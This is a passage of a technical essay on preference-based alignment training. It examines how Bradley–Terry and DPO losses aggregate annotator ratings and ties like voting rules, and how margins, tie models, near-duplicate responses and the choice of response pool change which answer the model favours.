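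Researchers still use the resulting dataset of about 61,000 training pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses it, as does *MAPES* (November 2026), which sorts the pairs by the criterion on which the two ratings differ most. This put 14,169 pairs in the helpfulness group and 5,749 in the truthfulness group. After setting aside some pairs for validation, the researchers cut each of the four groups to 5,457 pairs, which gives the criteria equal weight.

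Other developers use best-against-worst pairing. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, a judge model scored several responses from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the highest with the lowest. For safety prompts, they also required a score difference of at least 1 and dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

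In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared many such choices. They generated up to 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained four language models with DPO. When they paired the best response with the worst, generating more responses did not steadily improve the models and made Llama-3-8B-Instruct worse. They then chose seven points in each prompt's score distribution (the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean) and trained on all 21 pairs of these points.

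The best results usually came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. Trained on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. This was about 3 points higher than with best-against-worst pairs. The researchers suspected that best-against-worst pairs caused overfitting, because they produced the lowest training loss despite the lower win rate. When the losing response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate fell to 34.6 per cent.

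*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found in experiments that the quality of the winning response largely determines performance and that the loser's quality matters much less. Both studies found that better winners help, but the large drop that Xiao, Ye and colleagues saw suggests that the loser still matters when it is almost as good as the winner.

Neither study settles which voting rule is best. Xiao, Ye and colleagues used one reward model to score all the responses in their experiments, so the pairs contained no disagreement between people. Their results show which pairs work well for training when everyone shares a standard. A developer who chooses best-against-worst pairs because they train well also changes how the loss resolves disagreement.

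### What ratings lose

Turning ratings into pairwise labels discards the size of the gap between them. A response rated 5 gets one label over another response, whether the other is rated 1 or 4. Suppose three annotators rate X at 5 and Y at 4, while two rate X at 1 and Y at 5. Y has the higher average, 4.4 against 3.4, but X wins by three labels to two.

Expanding ratings into all pairs preserves some information about the size of rating differences when annotators rate many responses, because other responses can fall between two whose ratings are far apart. Keeping only one pair per prompt discards this information. Zephyr averages ratings across criteria, so a large difference on one criterion can outweigh small differences on the others, but the resulting label doesn't record how far apart the averages were.

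The lost information also indicates how reliable a label is. Meta asked the annotators for its Llama 2 models to rate how much better the preferred response was. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 per cent of helpfulness pairs marked "significantly better" but on only 54.7 per cent of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure, which is little better than chance. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the responses were clearly different. The plain loss gives strong and weak preferences equal weight.

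A partial remedy is to add a margin m to the loss, with larger values for stronger preferences:

−log σ(r(x) − r(y) − m).

The model must now score x higher than y by more than m before the loss on that label falls below 0.69. At equal rewards, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap has magnitude σ(m) for a label with margin m, compared with 1/2 for a label without one. Since σ(m) is always below 1, no margin can more than double a label's influence on the vote at that point.

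In the example of X and Y, suppose the margin is the difference in ratings divided by 4, so it is 0.25 for the three mild preferences and 1 for the two strong ones. X's lead in reward shrinks from 0.41 to 0.20. X would also stay ahead if the margin were any other fixed multiple of the rating difference. A developer could put Y ahead by giving mild preferences no margin and strong ones a margin above log 3, about 1.1. Margins can also widen the gap in reward. If three annotators prefer X, two prefer Y, and every label has a margin of 1, the gap is 0.73 instead of 0.41.

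Evidence on margins is mixed. Meta's tests for *Llama 2* found that margins helped on pairs with a clear difference but pushed rewards towards the extremes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculates the strength of each preference instead of asking annotators to rate it, and reports that margins based on this measure improved reward modelling when applied to all the data. On the strongest tenth of preferences, margins alone helped only slightly, because those differences were already large. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several losses designed to widen the gap between winner and loser but used the standard Bradley–Terry loss for its models. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit shrank as the data grew.

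A more basic objection is that people use rating scales differently. Khetan and Oh work with rankings because ratings are often unreliable and their scale varies from user to user. One person's 5 and 1 may express the same difference as another's 4 and 3, yet a margin gives the first person more influence, which also rewards exaggeration. Datasets can also use different scales. Cui and colleagues rescaled their margins to between 0 and 1 because mismatched scales could make training unstable, and they set the margin to zero for datasets that contained only rankings.

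Developers could likewise rescale each annotator's ratings to a common range. That would stop people from gaining influence just by using the ends of the scale, but it would hide the difference between someone who cares a lot about the answers and someone who barely cares.

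## How should a tie count?

Annotators who rate responses often give two of them the same grade, and some annotation forms offer "tie" as an answer. The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner and a loser for every label, so developers must decide how to handle ties. They can drop the pair, choose a winner at random, give each response half a win, or switch to a loss that assigns ties their own probability. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) also lists the option of giving both sides a full win.

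Dropping ties is common. Chen, Yang and colleagues note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) that Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs with a clearly better response and discarded pairs of similar ones. A newer method, GraphDPO, sorts the responses to a prompt into groups of equally good responses. According to *Beyond Pairs* (2026), it compares only responses from different groups, so a tie contributes nothing.

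Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B. Two prefer A, and 98 are indifferent.

| Treatment of ties | Votes for A | Votes for B | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 2 | 0 | No limit |
| Random winner | 51 on average | 49 on average | Varies around 0.04 |
| Half a win each | 51 | 49 | 0.04 |
| Full win each | 100 | 98 | 0.02 |

Suppose 2 of 100 annotators prefer A to B and the other 98 call it a tie. Dropping the ties makes A's win unanimous, so the reward gap grows without limit, just as it would if all 100 had preferred A. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives a gap of log(51/49), or about 0.04. Even in DPO with β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by only about 1.5.

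Choosing a winner at random for each of the 98 ties gives the same average result as half-wins but adds noise. B gets more votes than A 38 per cent of the time, although nobody prefers B. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that half-wins and forced choices have the same expected loss, but that half-wins make it harder for the model to fit noise. In their experiments, including some ties in the training data improved reward models.

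They assume in their proof that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers a response. For example, if 80 per cent would choose x over y, 60 per cent might vote for x and 40 per cent declare a tie. To make the assumption more plausible, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer the response. An annotator who follows that instruction is predicting how people would vote instead of voting, and is therefore a source of evidence in Coyne's terms.

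### Losses with a tie outcome

Two statistical models extend Bradley–Terry to ties. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published the first in 1967. With d = r(x) − r(y), it sets

P(x beats y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + κ·e^r(y)) = σ(d − log κ)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1)·σ(d − log κ)·σ(−d − log κ).

Roger Davidson published the second in 1970:

P(x beats y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y) + ν·√(e^r(x)·e^r(y)))

P(tie) = ν·√(e^r(x)·e^r(y)) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y) + ν·√(e^r(x)·e^r(y))).

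Rao and Kupper's κ and Davidson's ν control how common ties are, and the models reduce to Bradley–Terry at κ = 1 and ν = 0 respectively. Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't perceive differences below some threshold, here log κ. Davidson wanted the odds of x winning rather than y to stay at e^d however often people tie. Both models are still used, for instance in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026).

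Taking logarithms shows what each loss makes of a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model,

−log P(tie) = −log P(x beats y) − log P(y beats x) − log(κ² − 1).

The last term doesn't depend on the rewards, so a tie has the same effect as two labels, one in each direction. Each response gets a full win and a full loss. In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie is ν times the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, so

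−log P(tie) = −½·log P(x beats y) − ½·log P(y beats x) − log ν.

Here each response gets half a win and half a loss.

Chen, Yang and colleagues set the parameters so that equally good responses tie half the time, which means κ = 3 and, in the notation above, ν = 2. With these values, the gap for the 100 annotators is 0.04 under the Rao–Kupper loss and 0.08 under Davidson's. Davidson's gap is exactly twice the half-win Bradley–Terry gap because, at ν = 2, the two losses differ only in the scale of the rewards.

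These gaps are small only because the tie parameter was fixed in advance. If a developer estimated κ or ν from this pair alone, the gap would again grow without limit. The best fit predicts 2 per cent wins for A, 98 per cent ties and no wins for B, and the model can approach that only by raising the gap and the tie parameter together. Estimating one parameter from many pairs makes this less likely, provided that some of those pairs have votes on both sides.

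Modeling ties as a separate outcome doesn't guarantee a better fit either. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* found that Davidson's model fit its data clearly worse than the simple rules did. Many of the ties in that data came from a rule that counts small performance differences as ties, so they may not resemble the ties that people declare.

### Which treatments follow Borda?

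The proof that the Bradley–Terry loss follows the Borda rule requires the same total weight on every pair. If n annotators judge a pair and t of them declare a tie, dropping the ties leaves a total of n − t, while counting each tie as a full win for both sides raises it to n + t. Counting each tie as half a win for each side keeps the total at n, so the proof still works. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, report the matching result for Davidson's model. If every pair meets equally often, the model ranks items as a league table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of the tie parameter ν.

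The other treatments can produce a different winner. Suppose there are seven annotators. Three rank Y first and tie X and Z for second, two tie X and Z for first and rank Y last, and two rank X first, Y second and Z last. With Z's reward set to 0, the results are as follows.

| Treatment of ties | Reward of X | Reward of Y | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1.64 | 1.16 | X |
| Half a win each | 0.80 | 0.70 | X |
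| Davidson, ν = 2 | 1.59 | 1.40 | X |
| Full win each | 0.53 | 0.56 | Y |
| Rao–Kupper, κ = 3 | 1.00 | 1.04 | Y |

X and Z tie on five ballots. Counting each tie as a full win for both X and Z produces ten labels, which pull X's reward towards Z's enough to put Y ahead.

Holliday and colleagues distinguish two Borda scores for ballots with ties. The strict version counts only the votes in which an annotator prefers a response to a rival. The partial version adds half a vote for each annotator who is indifferent or who expressed no preference. In the example, the strict scores are 6 for X, 8 for Y and 2 for Z, and the partial scores are 8.5, 8 and 4.5.

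A loss that ignores ties ranks X first, whereas the strict score ranks Y first. Without the five ties between X and Z, X has a 2 to 0 record against Z, and the loss treats this as a perfect result from two annotators instead of a weak one from seven.

### If annotators share one standard

Dropping ties is easier to justify when annotators are all trying to judge the same underlying truth. In Davidson's model, the labels that remain after removing ties follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the true reward gap. Under this model, dropping ties makes the estimate of the gap less precise but doesn't bias it, while counting them as half-wins in the ordinary loss makes the estimate too small.

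Under the Rao–Kupper model, both treatments are biased. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) consider datasets that force annotators to choose, and assume that those who would have declared a tie pick a side at random. They prove that the learned gap is always too small, by up to log((1 + κ²)/(2κ)), or 0.51 when κ = 3. The table applies this result to a true gap of 1 and includes the corresponding calculations for the other cases.

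| How annotators behave | Gap after dropping ties | Gap with half-wins or random winners |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rao–Kupper, κ = 3 | 1.47 | 0.77 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction to the loss that restores the true gap. The correction requires knowing κ, but a dataset of forced choices contains no ties from which to estimate it.

If the annotators are voters, there is no true gap to recover. An indifferent annotator has given an answer, and removing it lets the few who have a preference decide the result as if everyone agreed with them. Some people would accept that for the ranking, since the other 98 lose nothing if A wins. The unlimited gap is harder to defend, because in DPO it can override almost any difference between the reference model's probabilities for the two responses.

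### Who loses influence?

Dropping ties also shifts influence toward annotators who give fewer of them. An annotator who rates four responses 5, 5, 1 and 1 prefers one response to the other in four of the six pairs, while one who rates them 5, 4, 3 and 2 does so in all six. If we expand the ratings into all pairs and drop the ties, the first annotator gets a third less weight than the second, although both rated the same number of responses. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives both annotators a total weight of 6.

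Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1 lose more labels, leaving only three. The strict Borda score puts each of the top three responses 1 point ahead of the worst, compared with 2 points under the partial score. An annotator who finds most answers good and one terrible therefore has less power to mark down the terrible one.

People differ widely in how often they declare ties. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to compare pairs of paintings on five criteria, with "tie" as one of three answers. The experts' tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 per cent, so dropping ties would discard about a quarter of one expert's labels and none of another's.

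The same experts also rated each painting from 1 to 5. The share of ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent across experts. An expert who gives 1 or 5 to 81 per cent of paintings must rate both paintings the same in at least about a third of all pairs, so converting ratings into pairwise preferences can create more ties than asking about the pairs directly.

Experts who declared ties more often agreed less with their group's overall ranking. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. That would be a reason to discourage ties in the instructions, but not to delete them afterwards. The comparison is also imperfect because each panel of five experts judged a different category of painting, and some categories may contain more paintings of similar quality.

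Zhao and colleagues kept the ties. They scored the paintings once with Elo, the chess rating system, counting a tie as half a win, and once with Davidson's model. The two methods agreed on 98.5 per cent of pairs. Such agreement is expected because both methods count a tie as half a win, though both also used the same reference ratings to fix the scale.

### Indifferent or never asked?

If a dataset stores only winners and losers, an annotator who saw no difference looks the same as one who never saw the pair. The two cases should be treated differently. Suppose two people voted between A and B, and 98 others have no recorded vote. If the 98 were indifferent, there is good evidence that the choice hardly matters to the group. If nobody asked them, their views are unknown, and the two votes are a very small sample.

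| Score for A against B | 98 indifferent | 98 never asked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Borda | 2 to 0 | 2 to 0 |
| Partial Borda | 51 to 49 | 51 to 49 |
| Half-wins for recorded ties only | 51 to 49 | 2 to 0 |

Only the last row distinguishes people who answered "tie" from people who were never asked. The DPO objective that Holliday and colleagues analyse counts only strict preferences, so it treats both groups as absent. The partial Borda score instead treats people who were never asked as if they had answered "tie". Recording ties as a separate answer avoids both problems, but there is still no finite reward gap that best fits a result of 2 to 0, so a penalty on large rewards remains useful when few people have judged a pair.

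The treatments differ less on the axioms introduced earlier. Dropping ties, counting them as half-wins, counting them as full wins and using either of the two tie models all satisfy anonymity, because the result depends only on how many people gave each answer. Random tie-breaking satisfies it only in the sense that swapping two ballots doesn't change the probability of any result.

All of these treatments of ties satisfy unanimity if every annotator judges every pair and gives consistent answers, for much the same reason that the Borda rule does. A stricter version of unanimity requires A to rank above B whenever someone prefers A and nobody prefers B. Random tie-breaking fails this test, as the 98 coin tosses showed, but the other treatments pass.

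### Training DPO on ties

In DPO, an even vote preserves the reference model's odds. If the reference model makes y six times as likely as x, and every annotator declares a tie, the loss is lowest when y is still six times as likely. Counting ties therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference model than dropping them would.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two new losses, DPO-RK and DPO-D, which replace the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of online posts, they used a model already trained with DPO to find the most evenly matched pair for each prompt, and counted these pairs as ties. About 15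 per cent of the summary pairs were ties.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. DPO-RK and DPO-D performed about as well with the ties as ordinary DPO did without them, and stayed closer to the reference model. The comparison disadvantages ordinary DPO, which had to count the slightly higher-scoring response in each tied pair as an outright winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues did not test counting a tie as half a win for each response, which would have been the fairer baseline.

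They also tested whether the models could tell clear pairs from ties on 7,960 new pairs of translations, half of them ties. The table shows the results for β = 0.1, with pairs classified by the Rao–Kupper formula.

| Training | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified | Reward gap on ties (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
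| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The last column shows the effect of dropping ties. The model trained only on clear pairs had an average gap close to zero on ties, but the individual gaps were enormous in both directions. It rated some responses far above others that were almost equally good.

All these ties came from automatic scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues knew of no large preference dataset with ties declared by people, and Liu, Ge and Zhu, who used language models to label ties, reported the same shortage. The experiments therefore show how the losses handle responses of similar quality, but not how they handle a population in which most people have no preference.

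### What does a tie mean in a public arena?

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7 per cent and "both are bad" 17.0 per cent, so more than a third of the votes had no winner.

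In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether a draw means that two models are equally good. They replayed three sets of arena votes in order and used the ratings at each point to predict the next result. Draws made up 30 to 40 per cent of the votes. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings raised prediction accuracy by 0.5 to 3 per cent in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the predictions still had to include draws. Removing the same number of votes at random did not help.

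Draws depended more on the prompt than on the models. They were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones, whereas the difference between two models' ratings had almost no effect. When any model can solve an arithmetic problem, a draw on it is little evidence of which model is stronger.

That is a good reason to ignore draws when rating models, but it doesn't apply to training a reward model on responses. If two models both answer a simple question correctly, their answers are equally good and the reward model should score them alike, so it makes sense to train it by counting the tie as half a win for each.

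Unlike a tie, a "both are bad" vote compares the answers with a standard instead of with each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied pairs of models that had not changed since release. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The rise also appeared when they compared individual voters' later votes with their earlier ones, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

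Counting "both are bad" as half a win for each model would make this change in standards look like a change in preference. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, and the share of decisive votes falls from 70 to 56 per cent, close to the drop Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate for January to August 2024. If each remaining vote counts as half a win for both models, the fitted gap between them shrinks from 0.48 to 0.38. Dropping those votes instead keeps the gap at 0.69.

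No version of the Bradley–Terry loss can represent the verdict itself, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged. A developer who wants to use the verdict needs a separate model of whether an answer is acceptable, and has to allow for the drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu corrected for the drift by estimating each month's shift from other unchanged models and subtracting it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

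## Does the choice of responses to compare affect the result?

Developers usually build the pool of responses to compare by sampling from one or more language models. A response's Borda score gives more weight to rivals that are sampled more often, so changing the pool can change the winner.

In the five-annotator profile, B wins 100 per cent of the votes against C, and A wins 60 per cent. Against the rest of the pool, A does 10 points better than B, if a response scores one half against itself. When C makes up a share p of the pool, B's lead over A is

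0.4·p − 0.1·(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above one fifth. With equal shares, p is one third and B wins. If the model that writes the responses produces C less than a fifth of the time, A wins.

Changing how often each response appears in the comparison pool can change which one DPO favours, even with unlimited data. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators have rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses, and the other half have rewards of 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses are equally common in the pool. DPO favours the second response over the first if the third makes up 2 per cent of the pool, but favours the first if the third makes up 4 per cent. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4 in both cases. The example relies on the first two responses splitting the vote almost evenly.

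Shirali and colleagues also found the effect in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated Borda scores. When all four answers were equally likely to be sampled for comparison, the third answer had the highest score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the winner. The respondents never compared the answers in pairs, so this result depends on the model used to estimate the rewards.

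### When some pairs get more labels

Developers may also label some pairs more often than others, which can affect the fitted rewards. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, apart from a constant, the Bradley–Terry loss is a weighted average of the mismatch between the observed and fitted vote shares on each pair. Each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. If some set of rewards fits every share exactly, the weights don't change the minimiser. Otherwise, minimising the loss allows larger errors on the pairs with fewer labels.

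No set of rewards fits all the vote shares in the five-annotator profile, so the result depends on the weights. If the pair A and B has more than twice as many labels as each of the other pairs, A moves into first place, even though the vote shares are the same.

With three responses and some labels on every pair, unequal label counts have the same effect as changing how common each response is in the pool. For example, having three times as many labels on A against B as on each other pair is equivalent to making A and B each three times as common as C. With four or more responses, most patterns of counts don't correspond to any pool. Neither does any pattern in which two of the responses are never compared. In these cases, the ranking need not be a Borda ranking of any kind.

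In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) study which properties still hold when the data are an arbitrary collection of comparisons. In one of their datasets, X beats Y by 6 to 4, Y beats Z by 100 to 1, and nobody compares X with Z.

| Response | Comparisons won | Share won | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Y | 104 of 111 | 94% | 0 |
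| Z | 1 of 101 | 1% | −4.61 |

X comes first, although Y has far more wins and a much higher share of wins. This ranking is reasonable, because X's only opponent was strong and most of Y's wins came against a weak one, but it is not the Borda ranking.

Combining datasets can then reverse a ranking they agree on. In a second dataset from Noothigattu and colleagues, X again beats Y by 6 to 4, but Z beats X by 100 to 1 and nobody compares Y with Z. X ranks above Y in each dataset alone. In the combined data, Y ranks first, Z second and X last, with a reward gap of about 1.95 between each response and the next. The lopsided results for Y over Z and Z over X outweigh X's narrow lead over Y.

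The choice of pairs can also violate unanimity, by giving a response a lower score than one that every annotator likes less. Suppose three annotators rank four responses, from best to worst, as X, Y, W, Z; W, Z, X, Y; and Z, X, Y, W. If developers collect labels only on Y against W, W against Z, and Z against X, the first response in each pair wins by 2 to 1. The loss fits these results exactly when Y scores log 2 above W, W scores log 2 above Z, and Z scores log 2 above X. Y therefore scores 3 log 2, or about 2.08, above X, even though all three annotators prefer X to Y.

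Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a weaker form of unanimity still holds. If X beats Y more often than it loses to Y, and also has more wins and fewer losses than Y against every other response, X can't rank below Y. Monotonicity also holds, meaning that an extra label for X over Y never lowers X's reward relative to any other response, however uneven the comparison counts are.

### Adding a near-copy

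Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer in a dataset may reflect how developers sampled and filtered responses as much as what people prefer.

Suppose the five annotators also see A′, a reworded version of A that all of them place just below A. Three now rank A, A′, B, C, and two rank B, C, A, A′. The Borda scores are 11 for A, 9 for B, 6 for A′ and 4 for C. The winner changes from B to A, though every annotator still ranks A, B and C in the same order as before. A gains five votes because all five annotators prefer it to A′, while B gains two from the annotators who rank it first.

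If the annotators can't tell the versions apart and each tie counts as half a win, it takes more copies to change the winner.

| Responses compared | A's score | B's score | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 7 | B |
| A′ added, just below A on every ballot | 11 | 9 | A |
| One exact copy of A added | 8.5 | 9 | B |
| Three exact copies of A added | 13.5 | 13 | A |
| Three exact copies of B added | 15 | 14.5 | A |

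The last row shows that copying a response can hurt it, because A wins 60 per cent of votes against each copy of B, while B only ties with them.

Social choice theorists call such candidates clones. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed that if every voter ranks two candidates next to each other, removing one should not change the result, except that the other may win in its place (Delemazure, 2026, *Independence of Approximate Clones*). Borda fails this test, as A′ shows. A few rules pass it, including instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes.

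Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to rewards. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses lie close together. A training method is robust to near-copies if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

- the two versions get rewards within δ of each other;
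- no existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

This condition is stricter than Tideman's, which requires only that the winner stay the same. It applies when the vote shares in the data match those in the population, because otherwise a copy could add useful information.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard loss fails by adding a single exact copy of a response. They construct a population in which X, Y and Z have Borda scores of 1.59, 1.50 and 1.41. Each score is the sum of a response's average vote shares against all three responses, including 0.5 against itself. Copying Z raises X's score to 2.04 and Y's to 2.14, because Y wins 64 per cent of votes against Z and X wins only 45 per cent. With the usual penalty on large rewards, the loss ranks responses by these scores, so Y overtakes X and at least one of their rewards must have changed by a fixed amount. No choice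 of ε can prevent this, because the copy is at distance zero from the original.

Developers could merge exact copies of a response before training. Near-copies are harder to handle, because any similarity cut-off would merge some pairs of responses and keep other, almost equally similar pairs separate.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response a weight w(x), the fraction of the response space that lies closer to x than to any other response in the data. They multiply the loss on each pair by w(x)·w(y), and the penalty on each reward by w(x). The ranking then follows the weighted score

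Σ w(y)·(share of votes for x over y), summed over every response y.

They illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a square of side 1. Adding a near-copy of the response at (1, 1) changes the weights as follows.

| Position | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

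Together, the two versions have a weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone, so that answer's total influence stays about the same and the other responses lose little. The method can also be seen as approximating the loss developers would get if annotators had compared every response in the space, with each missing response replaced by its nearest neighbour in the data.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to near-copies if every annotator's reward changes only gradually with position. They also assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so two very similar responses must split the vote almost evenly.

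A′ breaks that assumption because all five annotators prefer A to A′. Suppose A, B and C each start with a weight of one third, and A then splits its weight equally with A′. The weighted scores are 0.65 for A and 0.63 for B, so A still wins. If the annotators were indifferent between A and A′, A's score would be 0.57 and B would win. A unanimous vote over a typing error looks the same in the data as a unanimous vote over a serious mistake, and the weights don't correct for that.

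### A test with simulated annotators

Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. The same model also simulated three types of annotators.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
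| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The first dataset contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on randomly chosen topics. The second was the same size but added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which made descriptions of food about twice as common as those of art or romance. The researchers trained small neural networks on numerical representations of the text and averaged the results over 20 runs.

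With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second, as the Borda rule predicts. If the annotators follow their tastes exactly, romance leads art by 1.1 to 1.0 in Borda score with three topics. Doubling the food descriptions puts art ahead by 1.7 to 1.5, because art wins 70 per cent of votes against food and romance wins only 40 per cent. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three topics barely changed between datasets.

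The test shows that the effect can persist in a neural network when each response appears in only one comparison, a case the theory doesn't cover. But no people took part, and the researchers chose a population whose majority preferences form a cycle, which makes the ranking easy to change. They caution that the results don't show how common near-copies are in practice, and that ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so sharply by topic.

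### What counts as similar?

The main objection to the weighted loss is that developers have to define when two responses count as similar, even though they no longer have to find duplicates. According to Halpern and colleagues, the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen representation of the text, the measure of distance and the space of possible responses.

The way similarity between responses is measured can affect the winner. Two medical answers that differ by the word "not" may lie close together in a representation based on vocabulary, though annotators would judge them very differently. An unusual response gets a large weight because no other response lies near it. If C were such a response and its weight rose above one fifth, B would win the five-annotator profile even if the model almost never produced C.

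The choice of space is also partly arbitrary. In the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues first used a high-dimensional cube, though they acknowledge that many of its points may not correspond to any reasonable answer. When they restricted the space to points near the observed responses, romance again came first in both datasets. This is some reassurance, but only for one prompt.

Delemazure defines near-copies by how voters rank them, which avoids having to measure how similar the texts are. One measure is the share of voters who don't rank two candidates next to each other. Another is the average number of candidates that voters place between them. With four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting and two other well-known clone-proof rules can still fail under these definitions, however close the candidates are to being perfect clones.

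Near-clones caused less trouble in real votes. In data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberating groups, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one was to change the result. Applying this approach to language models would require data in which the same person ranks several responses, which a dataset of isolated pairs doesn't contain.

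### How developers end up with a particular pool

When developers sample several responses from one model, each response is compared most often with the model's most common answers. The Borda score then measures how often a response would beat the model's current output. This is useful if the aim is to improve on that model, so there is a case for not correcting for how common each answer is. But the score is a worse guide to which of several different answers people prefer, because it depends on how often the model repeats each one.

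Pairing responses from different models can replace annotators' judgement altogether. Pukdee and colleagues consider datasets in which the preferred response always comes from a "good" generator and the rejected one from a "bad" generator, and the two are drawn independently. The Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, and a response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. A response that the good generator produces 30 per cent of the time and the bad one 10 per cent gets a reward of log 3, or 1.10.

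Many developers draw several candidates and pair the best with a rejected response. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee (2026) shows that the learned rewards depend on both the number of candidates and the distribution they come from. When the rejected response is drawn independently, the learned rewards still rank responses in the same order as the underlying reward, assuming there is a single underlying reward. Drawing more candidates makes each comparison clearer but leaves fewer links between responses. The paper therefore recommends more candidates when labels are scarce and fewer when generating responses is the main cost.

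Filtering out pairs of similar responses partly solves the near-copy problem. If developers drop only the comparison between A and A′, B returns to first place. But both versions are still compared with B and C. With four versions of A, A wins even if developers drop every comparison among the four.

Some methods choose pairs based on what the model currently produces. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes one that draws the first response from the current model and the second uniformly from the remaining candidates. Suppose the model produces A 80 per cent of the time, B 15 per cent and C 5 per cent. Then 47.5 per cent of the labels compare A with B, 42.5 per cent compare A with C, and only 10 per cent compare B with C. With these proportions, the winner for the five-annotator profile is A instead of B.

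## Can normalising within a batch change the result?

A preference dataset is too large to process all at once, so developers train on minibatches, or batches, which are small sets of labels that the training program usually draws at random. For each batch in turn, the program calculates the average loss and changes the model slightly to reduce it.

This averaging doesn't change the voting rule if all batches are the same size and the divisor is fixed. With 32 labels in every batch, each label has a weight of 1/32 and each batch produces one step, so all labels count equally over a full pass through the data. A single batch can be unrepresentative of the full dataset, but these differences average out with small steps and a random order.

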